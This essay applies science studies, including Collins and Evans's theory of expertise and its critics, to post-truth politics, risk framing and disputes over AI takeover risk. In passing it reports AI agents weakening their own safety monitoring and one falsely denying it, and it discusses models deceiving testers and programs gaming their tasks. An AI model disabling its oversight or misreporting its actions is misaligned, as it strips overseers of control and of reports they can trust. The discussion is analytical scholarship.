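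Sismondo's editorial *Post-truth?* (2017), in *Social Studies of Science*, distanced STS from post-truth politics. STS researchers argue that knowledge could be otherwise, but very rarely that it could *easily* be otherwise. Making knowledge takes infrastructure, effort, ingenuity and ways of validating results, none of which a Twitter account provides. Sismondo expected that destroying the existing structures would be more likely to lead to authoritarian rule than to democracy. He found the field's debates about expertise "oddly irrelevant" when voters were rejecting experts wholesale. He conceded that STS gives reason to think a post-truth era more possible than most people imagine, since facts as we know them depend on practices and institutions that people could disrupt.

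Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017), in *STS as science or politics?*, accused Sismondo of repackaging the field's history. In their account, people before the second wave thought that scientific truth came only from scientific work. The second wave found that political work contributed too, which opened science to every kind of politics, including that of the radical right. They add that effort does not distinguish knowledge from post-truth, since propaganda such as Joseph Goebbels's also takes hard work. They concede that the views STS espoused were much of the time "consistent with post-truth", regardless of intent or influence. They propose that STS researchers act as experts on scientific consensus, but not on scientific findings. Such researchers could tell a government that a controversy is counterfeit, like those that tobacco and oil companies paid scientists to keep up.

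Michael Lynch answered that it was "the height of hubris" to credit STS with the methods others use to manufacture controversies. He also complained that both Fuller and Collins's group used "symmetry" so loosely that its connection to Bloor's rule was unclear. But he conceded that if many STS researchers do take symmetry as a reason to disparage established science and promote alternatives, then the field widely misunderstands it. He thought it at least as likely that much of the field had abandoned symmetry for more politically engaged work.

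The admission by Collins and colleagues is less damaging than it sounds, because many respectable ideas are consistent with post-truth politics, including the idea that any scientific theory may turn out to be wrong. A causal link would be far more damaging, but nobody in the exchange produced evidence of one.

STS could be at fault in a third way, by leaving its researchers with nothing to say against post-truth politics. In *STS, Post-truth, and the Rediscovery of Bullshit*, the philosopher Bennett Holman (2020) repeats, almost word for word, a complaint that the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh made about the political left in 2009. It describes two universes, one run by post-truth politicians and the other ruled by reality. Presented without its source, it reads like a liberal's description of Trump's America. A symmetrical analyst can explain why both sides talk like this, but Holman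 thinks the analyst needs some further standard to say which of them is faking. Michael Lynch would probably answer that nobody needs training in STS to recognise a lie. That seems right for the size of the crowd at Trump's inauguration, but less obviously so for vaccines or AI.

### What the third wave keeps and what it drops

"Abandons symmetry" is too coarse a charge, because Collins and Evans treat three judgements as independent of one another.

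- **Which expert is right.** Here they keep symmetry. Competent people disagree, and the analyst does not announce a winner.
- **Who is an expert.** Here they drop it when they give advice, though they add that nothing stops a researcher from studying expertise in the old relativist way.
- **Which fields count.** Here they move furthest from it. They disqualify astrology "by its content", however skilled the astrologer, while admitting that scientists' own arguments for excluding whole fields are often "risible or disingenuous oversimplifications".

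The first two judgements are hard to keep apart in an ongoing dispute. Collins and Evans themselves observe that scientists sometimes express disagreement by saying that their opponents aren't experts. An analyst who then decides who is an expert has joined the dispute, even if they don't say who is right. Calling the Cumbrian farmers experts in 1986 meant saying that the ministry should have listened to them about the fences, which is close to saying that the bentonite trial was badly designed.

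In 2002 Collins and Evans admitted that their position might involve "a degree of compartmentalisation", and said that the alternative was often paralysis. Such compartmentalisation is coherent in principle. A linguist can describe dialects without ranking them and still correct students' grammar. She would contradict herself only if she explained the spread of standard English by its correctness. A sociologist can likewise recommend the farmers to a committee and later study the committee, so long as the study does not explain the winners' success by their expertise and the losers' failure by something else.

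Effects are harder to separate than tasks. A sociologist who gets the farmers onto the committee helps cause its conclusions, so the later study would have to include the sociologist. A study can also influence the dispute it describes. According to William Lynch, Pam Scott, Evelleen Richards and Brian Martin argued in 1990 that a symmetrical analysis is almost always more useful to the side with less scientific credibility. That is plausible, since treating two unequal parties alike favours the weaker one.

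By 2017 Collins and colleagues had stopped relying on compartmentalisation. They noticed that STS researchers endorse some claims to expertise within their research as well as outside it. For instance, these researchers are indignant that officials ignored the farmworkers who sprayed the herbicide 2,4,5-T, because they think the workers knew something.

Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025), in *Virtual diversity revisited*, go further. They say that what the second wave discovered "wasn't wrong", but they want to reopen the question of what distinguishes science from other activities. They argue that science and politics may be as hard to separate as the oil and water in an emulsion and still be two substances. Their definition of science begins with the aspiration to find the truth about the observable world, whereas the 2002 paper had deliberately shifted attention from truth to expertise.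 Critics therefore have a better case against this work than against the 2002 paper, but not a conclusive one, because an analyst can see that people are trying to find the truth without knowing whether they have found it.

### Why one researcher fears an AI takeover and another does not

Suppose that Ruth and Daniel are machine learning researchers of the same age. Ruth thinks an AI takeover is likely, and Daniel thinks it is hardly worth discussing. A symmetrical explanation of their disagreement might go like this.

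Ruth wrote her doctorate on programs that learn by trial and error, and she watched them find ways to score well without doing their task. She now works for a safety organisation, where she looks for signs of deception in AI models. A foundation that regards AI takeover as a serious threat pays her salary. Her friends discuss takeover over dinner, and one who stopped worrying would feel out of place. Daniel wrote his doctorate on machine translation, where the failures were duller and the grand predictions kept proving wrong. He now works for a company that sells AI tools to hospitals, where he gets a model to do what the customers want. His salary depends on sales, and he owns shares in the company. His friends joke about takeover, so he would feel foolish bringing it up.

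Training, employer, funding and social circle thus explain both Ruth's alarm and Daniel's calm. A symmetrical account also includes the evidence each of them has. Ruth's programs did cheat and Daniel's were dull, and Bloor, who objected to leaving the natural world out of such explanations, would want both facts included. It is easy to write an asymmetrical account, which gives one person evidence and the other only a motive. Such an account might say that Ruth has looked at the evidence and Daniel has shares to protect, or that Daniel knows how the systems really work and Ruth has joined something like a sect.

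The account of how Ruth and Daniel came to their views would need no correction if AI systems took control in 2029, or if they had still not done so by 2060, so it contains no information about whether a takeover will happen.

It does help show how much their opinions are worth as evidence. If Ruth's organisation hires only people who already fear a takeover, then the fear its staff share is weak evidence of danger. If Daniel's company never promotes anyone who talks about takeover, its managers' calm is equally weak evidence of safety. An outsider who learns these things has no new reason to think either Ruth or Daniel is wrong, but has a reason to rely less on both their opinions.

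### The same facts for and against a speaker

Discrimination, in Collins and Evans's sense, starts from facts of this kind. They describe it as a social judgement about "who ought to be agreed with", as opposed to a scientific judgement about what to believe. But a listener can use nearly every such fact as a reason either for or against agreeing with someone.

| Fact | As a reason for trust | As a reason for doubt |
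|---|---|---|
| Ruth studied programs that cheat | She has seen a small version of what she fears | She has learned to see cheating everywhere |
| Daniel's company sells AI tools | He knows how AI behaves in real use | He would lose money if AI frightened people |
| A foundation pays Ruth | She does not need to sell AI | She needs the threat to stay serious |
| Daniel's friends are engineers who joke about takeover | They would catch a technical mistake | They would not notice a mistake they all share |

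A listener who already agrees with Ruth will tend to use the middle column for her and the last column for Daniel. This is the same pattern as in Fuller's translation table, applied to people instead of words.

Symmetry returns here as a rule of fairness. Anyone who asks who pays Ruth must also ask who pays Daniel. But the sociologist can stop once both beliefs are explained, while the listener wants to decide which speaker to trust more. If the answers favor neither speaker, discrimination can't help any further, and the listener has to go back to the technical arguments.

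A fact can break the tie if one would not expect it from a speaker who was just following their interests. Nearly everyone has interests, so having them distinguishes nobody. It would mean more if Daniel warned the public about his own company's model, or if Ruth announced that the danger she is paid to study had shrunk. A record of past statements helps too. The Cumbrian farmers knew that Sellafield's managers had something to protect, but they also remembered the secrecy after the fire. Collins and Evans warn that distrust is easy, and that the hard part is finding good reasons to trust someone.

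In the 1990s many British parents came to believe that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had caused their children's autism, and the doctor Andrew Wakefield encouraged this belief. His financial interests came out only later, so parents who judged him by his manner and medical title might well have trusted him. Collins and colleagues point out that epidemiologists had better evidence, since countries that adopted the vaccine had seen no detectable increase in autism. That evidence settled the question without any judgement of Wakefield's character, but nobody can compare countries in this way to find out whether AI will take over.

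Collins and his co-authors practise discrimination themselves. In 2002 Collins and Evans relied on Wynne's report that the sheep farmers had long mistrusted the authorities. By 2025, after a falling-out with Wynne over the vaccine, Collins and his co-authors were "uneasy" about taking that report on trust, although they accepted it for the sake of argument. A symmetrical sociologist would mention the quarrel in explaining their change of mind. They instead say that Wynne tends to write as if representing a client. According to them, he reported that some farmers hosted ministry scientists and learned from them, but he gave no account of how the scientists experienced it. Their objection is therefore that he did not treat the two sides alike.

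## The objection that framing the question comes before sorting experts

Brian Wynne had objected to the third wave almost from the start. *Social Studies of Science* published Collins and Evans's paper in 2002 and a symposium on it in June 2003. The critics included Sheila Jasanoff (*Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, 2003), Wynne (*Seasick on the Third Wave?*, 2003) and Arie Rip (*Constructing Expertise*, 2003). Collins and Evans replied in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003).

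Collins and Evans ask who is qualified to answer a technical question. Jasanoff and Wynne argue that somebody has already decided which question to ask and which harms to count, and that this choice, which sociologists call framing, is political. If Jasanoff and Wynne are right, even a perfect method of sorting experts may only produce good answers to a question that many citizens would not have asked.

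### What the critics put first

In his subtitle, Wynne announced an attack on "the hegemony of propositionalism". Propositionalism is the habit of treating every public dispute involving science as a dispute over whether some proposition is true, such as "this crop is safe to eat". Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, complains that readers took him for a romantic who thinks the public knows better than scientists. He grants that scientists know more about the technical questions they trained for. He had argued that every citizen is qualified to help decide what the public issue is. People who dislike genetically modified crops may worry about who will own and control the technology, or about scientists who exaggerate what they can predict. A regulator who asks only about risks to health and the environment leaves those worries out.

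The omission also affects how officials see their critics. If they take the issue to be risk, and experts have found the risk to be small, they conclude that anyone who still objects must have misunderstood the science. Sociologists call this the deficit model, because it attributes dissent to a lack of knowledge. Wynne thinks institutions keep renouncing the model and then reinventing it because their framing leaves them no other explanation for dissent. This is probably his best argument, because it explains why officials who have read the sociology keep making the same mistake.

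Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy at Harvard, focuses more on institutions. In *Judgment Under Siege*, Jasanoff (2005) observes that governments now often ask scientists questions that no single discipline can answer, so they are in effect asking for judgement. She distinguishes three "bodies" that make expert advice legitimate: the body of knowledge, the bodies of the experts themselves, and the committees and other bodies through which experts advise. Each country she studied relies too much on one of them. American officials stress good science. British officials look for individuals with sound judgement and a record of public service, but this approach did not prevent the "mad cow" disaster of the 1990s. German officials build committees that represent every relevant viewpoint, and then see no need for outsiders to intervene. Collins and Evans's classification is mostly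 about the second body, the experts themselves.

Rip thought the core-set was the wrong place to start. He wanted sociologists to begin earlier, by studying how esoteric sciences take shape and who protects them while they grow. In Cumbria, government scientists could draw on existing research into lowland clay, but hardly anyone had measured caesium on the high fells. Anyone who sorts the available experts takes for granted the earlier decisions about which experts there would be.

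### Judgement inside a risk estimate

An American dispute over cancer regulation shows how much such choices affect technical work. In the late 1970s, federal agencies had to identify carcinogens before they harmed people, and relied partly on tests that gave animals high doses. To apply the results to people, regulators assumed that no dose is safe, that risk falls in proportion to the dose, and that humans respond like the most sensitive animals tested. The affected industries called these assumptions scientifically untenable.

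Suppose, with invented figures, that a chemical causes tumours in 10% of rats at a thousand times the dose that people receive. On the regulators' assumptions, the human risk is one in ten thousand, or 10,000 cases among a hundred million people. But if the chemical causes no tumours below some dose, and people receive less than that, there will be no cases. The experiment can't show which is right, because detecting a risk of one in ten thousand would take a vast number of rats. Someone has to choose which to assume, and the choice will depend on whether that person is more afraid of missing a carcinogen or of banning a harmless product.

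In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, published an influential report that defined risk assessment as purely technical and assigned economic and social considerations to a separate activity, risk management. Jasanoff points out that background studies for the same report had found value judgements in risk assessment too. The separation nevertheless became the standard way of talking about regulation in the United States. Collins and Evans's technical and political phases resemble it, and the rat example raises the same problem for them, because experts cannot finish the technical work without making a choice that seems to belong to politics.

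Courts face a related difficulty when they decide which fields to hear. Thousands of plaintiffs sued over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug they suspected of causing birth defects. Judges had to decide whether to admit epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and statistical reanalyses of earlier studies. A review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist (2008) mentions these lawsuits and concludes that the book's classification of expertise works when one speciality is clearly relevant, but less well when several compete. A juror could know who has contributory expertise in chemistry without knowing whether chemistry is the relevant field.

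### Two readings of the Cumbrian farmers

Collins and Evans see the Cumbrian sheep farmers as specialists whom other specialists ignored. Wynne says defining the farmers' expertise was never his main concern.

One farmer's brother helped on the farm and also worked at the Sellafield nuclear plant, as did some of the neighbours. The farmer told Wynne that blaming Sellafield for the caesium might weaken local commitment to the plant, which was central to the local economy, and might damage relationships he valued. Yet his farming contacts from further away did blame Sellafield, though they were careful about saying so where it mattered. He knew he was torn between the two groups. The ministry wanted to know how much caesium was in the lambs, but he also had to work out whom he could believe without putting his relationships or local support for the plant at risk.

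Wynne argues from such cases that when people talk about a risk, they are always also talking about their dependence on the institutions that manage it. Collins and Evans would put the farmer's knowledge of sheep in the technical phase and his worry about his family and neighbours in the political phase. Wynne thinks this wrongly keeps the worry out of the technical discussion. The authorities had presented it as a scientific finding that Sellafield was not to blame, so doubts about the authorities were also doubts about the science.

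Each reading explains something the other does not. Collins and Evans can explain why the bentonite trial failed, and Wynne can explain why a better trial would not have restored the farmers' trust. But Wynne's reading depends on matters of fact more than he admits. The farmer faced a dilemma partly because the caesium had an actual source. If all of it had come from Chernobyl, his friends would have been wrong about Sellafield, however good their reasons for suspicion.

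### The third wave's reply

Collins and Evans accept that framing is political. They assign it to the political phase and want experts to deal with the technical questions that remain. Wynne objects, using the example of nuclear power. He says they treat it as only a question of safety because, in their view, parliament has already settled everything else, and he calls this absurd. He has a point, since a parliament can vote for power stations without ever discussing whether "safe" covers waste that will outlast the state. But he also calls imposing such framings "dictatorial", which seems too strong where voters can replace the people who chose the question.

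In *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*, Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010) tried to fill the gaps in the theory. They suggest that the 2002 paper met hostility partly because its terms were confusing and it did not discuss the institutions that mediate between science and society. They also admit that it had a "political vacuum" at its center. They mainly want to combat "technological populism". They advise governments to ask and answer as many technical questions as is reasonable, publicize the answers as widely as possible, and then make a decision, which is always political.

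This is a better reply to Wynne than the separation into phases, because nobody has to settle on one framing. A regulator can ask how a modified crop affects health, seed prices and farmers' debts, and publish all the answers. Somebody must still judge how many questions are reasonable, and a ministry or a large company will usually have more influence on that judgment than a farmer.

The cancer problem has a partial remedy of the same kind. Experts can report both figures, one in ten thousand if risk is proportional to dose and zero if there is a threshold, and let elected politicians decide how cautious to be. This works only for assumptions that experts know they are making. Jasanoff's remedy also covers those they are unaware of. She would treat experts as delegates who make judgements on the public's behalf, under assumptions that the public can review at any time.

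### The Owls

In their 2017 book *Why Democracies Need Science*, Collins and Evans proposed the missing institution, whose members they call the Owls. The essay *Do democracies need knOWLedge?* lists their other birds, which are eagles (scientists), hawks (scientific fundamentalists) and vultures (philosophers who act as apologists for science).

According to the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Common Sense Keeps Breaking Through*, most of the Owls would be sociologists of science, and a few would be sociologically minded scientists. They would advise a government on what specialists in a field agree about, how strongly they agree, and whether an apparent controversy is real. They would not say which side is right. Whether physicists agree is a fact about physicists, so a sociologist can be an expert on it without being a physicist. The government could still go against the consensus, but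 it would find it harder to misrepresent.

Shalizi likes the proposal and would attach a report from the Owls to each report by the US National Academy. He agrees that it need not dictate policy, since a government can accept what the science implies and still have better reasons for doing something else. He is less sure that anyone can judge the state of a scientific debate without judging the science. He also asks why politicians should listen to sociologists who spent their careers undermining the idea that science gives reliable information about the world. That complaint is somewhat weaker if the sociologists used relativism only as a method, but politicians can hardly be expected to know the difference.

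*Do democracies need knOWLedge?* objects that a consensus may be wrong. That is possible, but the Owls would report on expert agreement, and Collins and Evans never promised more than the best available decision.

A more serious difficulty is finding the consensus, and it came up in a debate about American courts. The law professor Edward Cheng had proposed that juries should stop assessing scientific evidence themselves and defer to whatever the relevant expert community believes. Evans (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, welcomed the principle but found three complications:

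1. The amount of agreement depends on the wording. More specialists will accept that X and Y are correlated than that X causes Y.
2. Several communities may each have a consensus, and these may contradict one another.
3. Experience-based experts may deny that scientific research covers everything relevant.

The second complication concerns fingerprint evidence. Fingerprint examiners say their identification method is reliable, while a community of academic critics says nobody has established this. A court that consults only the examiners will find a consensus and miss the dispute.

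Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, would leave the matter to the judge at a pretrial hearing. Witnesses would describe what their field believes instead of giving their personal views, and the judge would decide which description to trust. Caudill, Collins and Evans regard this as a social judgement that judges can get better at with practice. Even if they can, practice in judging witnesses will not show a judge whether the relevant community is the examiners, their critics or both. The Owls would have the same problem, because they can measure agreement only after somebody has decided whose agreement matters.

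### Extinction as a choice of question

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that the alarm was loudest among the technology's developers. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, criticise him for presenting the statement as the uniform view of experts, who disagreed deeply. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning to the European Parliament.

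Asking about extinction favours certain experts. People who build powerful AI systems seem like the obvious experts on whether those systems could kill everybody, but not on policing or unemployment.

Suppose a government wants AI agents to run its benefits office. If it asks whether the agents could escape control, it will call AI safety researchers. If it asks whether the agents will wrongly refuse claims, it will need statisticians, welfare lawyers and people who have claimed benefits. If it asks what happens once the state cannot manage without one company's software, it will want economists and competition lawyers. A reassuring answer to one of these questions would not answer the other two.

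The phrase "loss of human control" also reflects a framing choice, because it treats humans as a single party. If one company kept perfect control of an AI system that ran everything else, nearly everyone would have lost control, but the phrase would not literally apply because some humans would still have it.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that talk of existential risk already shapes policy and draws attention away from the harms AI causes now. They searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024, found 233 entries on AI and existential risk, and selected 81 papers for close reading. Many of these papers present humans and machines as competitors, and a considerable proportion connect loss of control with machines becoming conscious or autonomous. Few discuss infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to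 focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on how people and institutions use AI now, because any future AI will develop from those conditions.

Their review is good evidence about the 81 papers but weaker evidence about the wider debate, which they acknowledge takes place mostly in blogs, books and commentaries. They are also unconvincing about who benefits from the framing. They write that the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped to move existential risk to the centre of US policy. But Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, would be unlikely to promote the cause of people who fear AI, since he dismisses them as "naive ideologues" or self-interested opportunists.

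Machine learning researchers have criticised the framing too. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by four of them, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argues that governments can pass only so many laws a year, and that making extinction a global priority would leave less time and attention for surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. The framing can also change what a law does. A government trying to stop a rogue AI from emerging might restrict the open release of models and training data, which could make AI systems less transparent and protect monopolies.

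### Whether the risk depends on the question

Defenders of the third wave can reply that politicians may choose which question to ask, but their choice does not change the answer. If the agents in the benefits office have learned to hide their actions from supervisors, they will do so even if parliament asked only about refused claims. Similarly, Christiano's estimate of even odds does not become more or less accurate because a legislature spends the year on surveillance. Calling extinction a framing therefore does not show that extinction is unlikely.

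This seems right, and it is a problem for some of the critics, because their case depends on the risk being small. Richards and colleagues compare rogue AI to an asteroid strike, which governments spend little on because it is so improbable. The comparison works only if extinction by AI is also improbable. They argue that it is, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and maintenance, and because fully automating the economy would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. These are factual claims about technology, and some of what their essay says about the weaknesses of AI in 2023 is out of date. If Christiano is even roughly right, few people would still rank takeover below disinformation.

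Facts also bear on which question to ask. A public that chooses its questions without any estimate of the risks may overlook the largest one. If it leaves the choice to the people who make the estimates, it will probably get the questions they already work on. A legislature can avoid both mistakes by collecting possible harms from a wide range of people, asking specialists for a rough estimate of each, and then reconsidering which ones deserve a full inquiry. Collins and Evans's scheme allows this, since it puts the two phases in no fixed order. Wynne could accept it too, provided that citizens take part in the reconsideration and are not consulted only at the beginning.

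The procedure will not end every disagreement about priorities. Two people can agree that an AI takeover has a 1% chance and that biased software will certainly harm thousands of benefit claimants, and still disagree about which to deal with first. Neither has made a technical mistake, so no AI expert can settle the disagreement.

### Two advisory bodies on AI

Governments have set up two international bodies to summarise what researchers know about AI. Like the Owls, neither is supposed to tell governments what to do.

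The International AI Safety Report came out of Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher who signed the extinction statement. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel. The writers had full discretion over the content, but governments had set the subject, which was the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce those risks. The second edition, published in February 2026, is narrower and concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

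The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. After an open call for candidates, the secretary-general proposed forty members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. Many are computer scientists, but the journalist Maria Ressa is also a member. The panel is to produce an annual summary of research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. This framing is wider than the safety report's, with the large exception that the mandate leaves out military uses.

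The safety report is closer to the Owls in how it handles disagreement. On loss of control, the 2025 edition states that some experts find it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe. Reporting these differences is honest and more useful than forcing a consensus. But the Owls would also try to find out how many specialists hold each view and in which fields they work. A minister who reads only the three positions can't tell a field that is evenly split from one with a few dissenters at each end. The UN panel's mandate is to bring research findings together, which also differs from measuring how far researchers agree.

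Neither body's membership is much like that of the Owls, since both consist mainly of people who work on AI or its effects, whereas most of the Owls would be specialists in how scientists reach agreement. Bareis and colleagues describe Bengio as an influential spokesperson on existential risk, so a sceptic may discount his report's account of the disagreement even if it is fair. In Jasanoff's terms, the safety report depends partly on trust in an eminent individual, as British advice does, while the UN panel is more like a German committee that tries to represent everyone.

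Both bodies also avoid recommending policies, but this does not make them neutral. Pamuk argues in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* that people expect advisory committees to be both neutral and useful, although useful advice requires judgements about values and goals. Experts who give ten pages of a summary to loss of control and two to unemployment are advising readers on what to worry about, even if they recommend no policy.

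Either body could easily become more like the Owls by asking a broad sample of researchers how likely they consider each outcome and publishing the spread of answers by field. But governments would still have chosen the outcomes, and autonomous weapons would still be missing from the UN panel's list.

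## Whether the future of AI is a question that has experts

It is not obvious that researchers know something relevant to a question about the next few years of AI, though an advisory body that publishes their estimates field by field assumes they do. Collins and Evans thought in 2002 that a theory of expertise also needed a classification of sciences, because the right people to ask depend on the kind of question.

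### Four kinds of science

Normal science has no major disputes left, so a government can consult the specialists in the field without trouble, unless a court case or a larger controversy reopens a settled question.

Golem science is science that its specialists could settle but haven't yet. The name comes from a powerful, clumsy clay creature of Jewish legend, which Collins and Pinch had used as an image of science. The examples in 2002 were whether certain genetically modified potatoes damaged the stomach linings of rats, and how strong the link was between "mad cow" disease and its human counterpart. Collins and Evans see no reason for anyone outside a specialist laboratory or medical school to influence the answers. But somebody has to decide what people may eat in the meantime, and the specialists can't decide that alone, because they don't have the answers yet and may be working on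 different questions from the public's. The public therefore has a larger share in the decision than in normal science. Its share shrinks as the specialists come to agree, which may take decades.

Historical science studies a unique course of events that nobody can repeat in a laboratory, such as long-term weather or the effect of modified crops on a whole ecosystem. These systems are too complicated to model accurately, and chaotic processes may make prediction impossible. Since no agreement is in sight, the institutions that bring experts and citizens together must be more permanent than in Golem science.

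A historical science is reflexive if the outcome also depends on what people decide to do. "The Third Wave of Science Studies" uses global warming as its example. A climate forecast needs future emissions as an input, and these depend on political and ethical debates that have not happened yet. Expertise in politics, policy and society therefore belongs in the technical phase, while citizens still have their say in the political phase. The public also matters because many remedies work only if large numbers of people take part.

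Global warming now looks like several questions, so it is better to classify individual questions than whole topics. Climate scientists agree that human emissions are warming the planet, as many already did in 2002, but the temperature in 2100 remains uncertain because nobody knows how much people will emit. Climate scientists can still usefully calculate the warming for each of several emissions paths, and they leave it to others to judge which path the world will take.

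### Claims about AI, sorted

Collins and Evans treat widely used technologies, such as cars and computers, separately from the four kinds of science. Users know things about these products that designers don't, and manufacturers consult the most skilled users. AI assistants obviously belong in this category too.

| Question | Kind | Who has relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|
| How does a given model score on a fixed test? | Normal science | Machine learning researchers |
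| Does an AI assistant save nurses time? | Public-use technology | Its developers and the nurses |
| Does a given model deceive its testers? | Golem science | Researchers who study that model |
| Why did OpenAI's agents weaken its monitoring? | Golem science | Researchers with access to the agents and their records |
| How would thousands of AI agents affect one another over several years if nobody intervened? | Historical science | Machine learning researchers and specialists in complex systems |
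| When will AI outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation? | Reflexive historical science | Machine learning researchers, economists and people who do the work |
| Will AI escape human control within three years? | Reflexive historical science | Machine learning researchers, AI safety researchers and social scientists |
| Should governments slow AI development? | Political question | Nobody has a special say, though experts can inform the decision |

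The monitoring question comes from two cases that OpenAI described in October 2026. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

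This is Golem science because the possible explanations predict different things. If the agents were only trying too hard to finish a task, they should leave the monitoring alone whenever it doesn't get in the way. If they weaken it even then, that explanation is a poor one. Researchers can test this by running the agents many times, both with monitoring that gets in the way and with monitoring that doesn't. Citizens have every right to an opinion on whether OpenAI should keep using such agents, but that opinion is not evidence about why the agents acted as they did.

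Deception is harder to test for, because it raises the experimenter's regress again. When a test finds no deception, the model may be honest or the test may be poor. Researchers can train a model to deceive in a known way and see whether their test catches it. That helps, though a model that learned to deceive on its own may do so differently.

AI also differs from the physics that Collins studied in two ways that make agreement harder to reach. Physicists who doubted a gravitational-wave detector could build their own, but few people outside a company can study its unreleased models, so the core-set for a question about those models may consist largely of the company's employees. Physicists can also keep studying gravitational waves for decades, whereas companies replace their models within months, and people could easily lose interest in a model before a dispute about it is settled.

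Whether AI will escape human control within three years depends partly on how training shapes a model's goals, which specialists might settle. The rest depends on people, such as whether a company ahead of its competitors would stop if its own tests gave alarming results, or whether two governments could each verify that the other had stopped. These are questions of fact about institutions, and machine learning researchers have no special training in them.

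Waiting to see what happens won't settle the dispute, because one period without a takeover can't show whether the chance of one was 50% or 1%. If Christiano's warning leads governments to restrict AI and no takeover occurs by November 2029, his supporters will say the warning worked and his critics will say there was never much danger.

Christiano's estimate partly avoids this problem, because it assumes that development continues as fast as possible. It is like a climate projection for one emissions path, in that others have to judge how likely the path is. Still, assuming full-speed development doesn't settle how carefully companies would watch their systems or whether they would switch one off. Any such condition always leaves some human decisions open, so social scientists could contribute even to the conditional estimate. It is also hard to think of a purely historical question about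 AI, since people build and run it, and the example in the table needs the words "if nobody intervened" to count as one.

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz offered a rival to Collins and Evans's approach. They used the name "post-normal science" for cases in which the stakes are high and knowledge is very uncertain, a description that fits AI risk well. They wanted an extended peer review, in which non-scientists contribute their own facts. Collins and Evans object that this doesn't say who qualifies as a peer, and that it doesn't separate the questions specialists could settle from the rest. Collins and Evans advise running the technical and political processes in parallel and giving the political one priority at first, because further research is unlikely to solve a political problem in time.

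Collins and Evans also repeat Yearley's complaint that people will disagree about which cases are post-normal. The same complaint applies to their own classification. An engineer may believe that keeping control of AI only requires finding the right training method, which would make the problem Golem science and leave it to engineers. A political scientist may believe that companies would not use the method even if they had it. Their disagreement about the future of AI affects which of them should be in the technical phase.

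### Which fields count

Somebody has to decide that a field is relevant before anyone can ask who its experts are. Collins and Evans draw four boxes, two for the experts and the inexpert in mainstream fields such as astronomy, and two for the same groups in fringe fields such as astrology. Most of their paper is about the mainstream fields, where they want people like the Cumbrian sheep farmers to be classed as experts. They offer only a few remarks, which they call "groping", on the choice between mainstream and fringe.

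"The Third Wave of Science Studies" cites Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, who distinguished five types of expert by the source of their authority. Nearly everyone accepts the authority of Type I experts, such as physicists, because they believe physics works. Type II experts have authority only within a restricted group, as theologians do. Type III experts create their own following, like the founders of a new therapy. Types IV and V get their followings from organisations, such as professional agencies that promote a new kind of expert and government departments that become its customers.

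AI safety researchers could fit almost any of these types. Critics who call them a sect place them in Type II. Government institutes that test AI models have made some researchers Type V. Those who also build models share in the Type I authority of machine learning, which rests on products that visibly work. But Turner's scheme describes why people listen to experts, not whether they should. Even Type I authority counts for less here than it seems to, because building a working chatbot doesn't show that its makers can foresee what governments will do about chatbots.

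Collins and Evans focus mostly on Type I, and admit that they have no finished argument for stopping there. Their best answer is a test of continuity, under which a field counts if people who had mastered it could reasonably claim a place in the core-set for the decision at hand. Sheep farming passes in the Cumbrian case because what farmers know about grazing connects with what ecologists know about caesium. Astrology and theology fail because they do not connect with radiation ecology.

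AI safety research passes this test as far as machine learning is concerned. Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train models whether or not their engineers worry about an AI takeover. The two fields also share employers, since Anthropic, where Hubinger works, builds some of the most capable models. Some eminent machine learning researchers, such as Bengio, also worry about a takeover.

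The training method is the best of this evidence. The involvement of eminent individuals is weaker evidence, because an eminent scientist can also take up a fringe idea, as Fleischmann did with cold fusion. A count of papers co-written by safety researchers and other machine learning researchers would be better evidence than a list of names. Shared employers are evidence of contact, but they also make people less independent. If the same few companies pay both the researchers who build the models and those who look for dangers in them, agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence.

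Sceptics about AI risk qualify as experts just as easily as people who warn about it. Richards and Agüera y Arcas, who argued against the idea in their essay, are machine learning researchers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative".

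Shared conferences and joint papers can confirm that two fields are continuous, but fields can be continuous without them. The farmers and the ecologists shared no conferences, yet their knowledge was continuous because it concerned the same sheep. Collins and Evans describe turning such links into contact between people as part of their own job. A historian of arms control who has never met a machine learning researcher may still know something about how rival governments behave when both fear a new weapon.

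### Signs of a fringe and of a counterfeit dispute

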